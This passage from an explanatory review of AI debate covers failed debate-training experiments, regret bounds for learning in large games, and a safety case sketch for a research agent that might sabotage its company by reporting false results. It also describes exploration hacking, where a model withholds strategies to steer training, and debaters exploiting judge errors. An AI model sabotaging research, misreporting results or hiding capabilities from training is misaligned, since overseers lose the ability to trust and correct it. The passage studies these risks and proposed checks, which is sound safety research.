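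Guan and Hou say that the agents converged to "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. Probabilities near 50 percent do convey very little, but the measurements give little sign that the prover learned to exploit anything. It behaved almost the same as the original model, and Guan and Hou note that a prover that never learned would probably have done about as well. Training most likely failed to start, rather than leading the players to a bad equilibrium.

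Guan and Hou also call the failure structural and argue that it wasn't merely a result of small scale. This is hard to accept because, as they acknowledge, they used small models, short debates and a noisy checker, and didn't test obfuscated arguments. The theorem describes what happens when the players use suitable strategies, which these players never came close to doing. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the theorem's guarantee would hold between capable players, and Guan and Hou agree that they don't refute the framework.

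The results count against the idea that good incentives are enough to make training work. Poor subclaims made the checker's verdicts noisier, noisy verdicts gave the estimator less to learn from, and a poor estimator gave the prover no clear target. Guan and Hou propose fixing the checker first, then training the estimator on good subclaims before it faces a prover that is also learning. If an estimator with accurate probabilities and a prover that could reliably exploit inaccurate ones still settled on false answers, that would be much stronger evidence against the protocol.

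### Whether players can learn an equilibrium

One obstacle to learning is that there are far too many possible arguments to try them all. A message of 1,000 yes-or-no symbols, for example, has 2^1000 possible versions. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask what players can learn in such a game if they have an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

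The measure of learning is *external regret*, how much more a player would have earned by repeating the single best move in every round, given what the opponent did. If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most δ per round, each player's average strategy guarantees a payoff within 2δ of the value of the game. Low regret therefore brings the players' average strategies close to equilibrium.

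An oracle that always returns the exact best reply isn't enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if they match. Alice always makes the best reply to Bob's past choices by picking the side he has chosen more often, or heads if there is a tie. Bob can predict this and choose the other side, so he wins every round. His choices alternate between heads and tails, so Alice would have won half the rounds by sticking to either one.

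Adding random noise to the score of each possible move before choosing the highest makes Alice harder to predict. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, with *N* possible moves, the regret of efficient methods that use only exact best replies can grow as fast as √*N*. With noise, the expected regret after *T* rounds grows in proportion to √(*T* ln *N*). For 2^1000 messages and payoffs between 0 and 1, average regret would fall to 0.05 after roughly 280,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Without noise, the corresponding bound involves 2^500.

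Chen and colleagues also give a new method that at the same time limits *internal regret*, the amount a player could have gained by replacing one move with another every time they played it. Limiting internal regret matters mostly in games that aren't zero-sum, where it leads to a stronger kind of equilibrium. They also added noise to AI debates, which improved the outcome in some settings.

These results show that a player can learn despite the vast number of possible messages, provided that it can find the best reply among all of them. Training a language model does not guarantee this, because it reinforces only responses that the model happens to produce. The theorem also takes the judge's rule as given, so if the best reply is a trick that fools the judge, a perfect oracle will find it.

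### What the experiments test in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A *safety case* gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

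1. Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting is safe enough to tolerate the errors that remain.

The training experiments bear mostly on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues tested it by pairing Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and Bob with slightly earlier and later versions of Alice. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40 percent of the way through training, and Bob after about 25 percent. They saw no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies. This is evidence of a local equilibrium at best, since neither player faced an opponent with a radically different strategy. Guan and Hou's experiments provide no evidence that their players reached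 even a local equilibrium.

A more worrying possibility is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. As one check, Buhl and colleagues propose training one debater, Bob, further while the other, Alice, stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't holding back. None of these experiments tested for exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

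Evidence on the second claim is more indirect. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilful, which is consistent with the claim. In the mathematics experiment, debate training slowed or prevented the judge's decline, but about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak. Some of these errors must be due to limited ability, because training on the answer key still left 23 percent wrong. Bob's success with long critiques is a more direct problem for the claim, which requires that judges make no large systematic errors that debaters can exploit.

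None of the experiments tests the third or fourth claim. The third would require debates about a model's work while the model is in use, with regular retraining on the results. The fourth depends on the setting as much as on the model. If a research agent takes 1,000 actions and 1 percent are wrong, it makes about ten errors, so the claim holds only if serious sabotage would take many more errors than that. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques don't yet make the overall argument strong.
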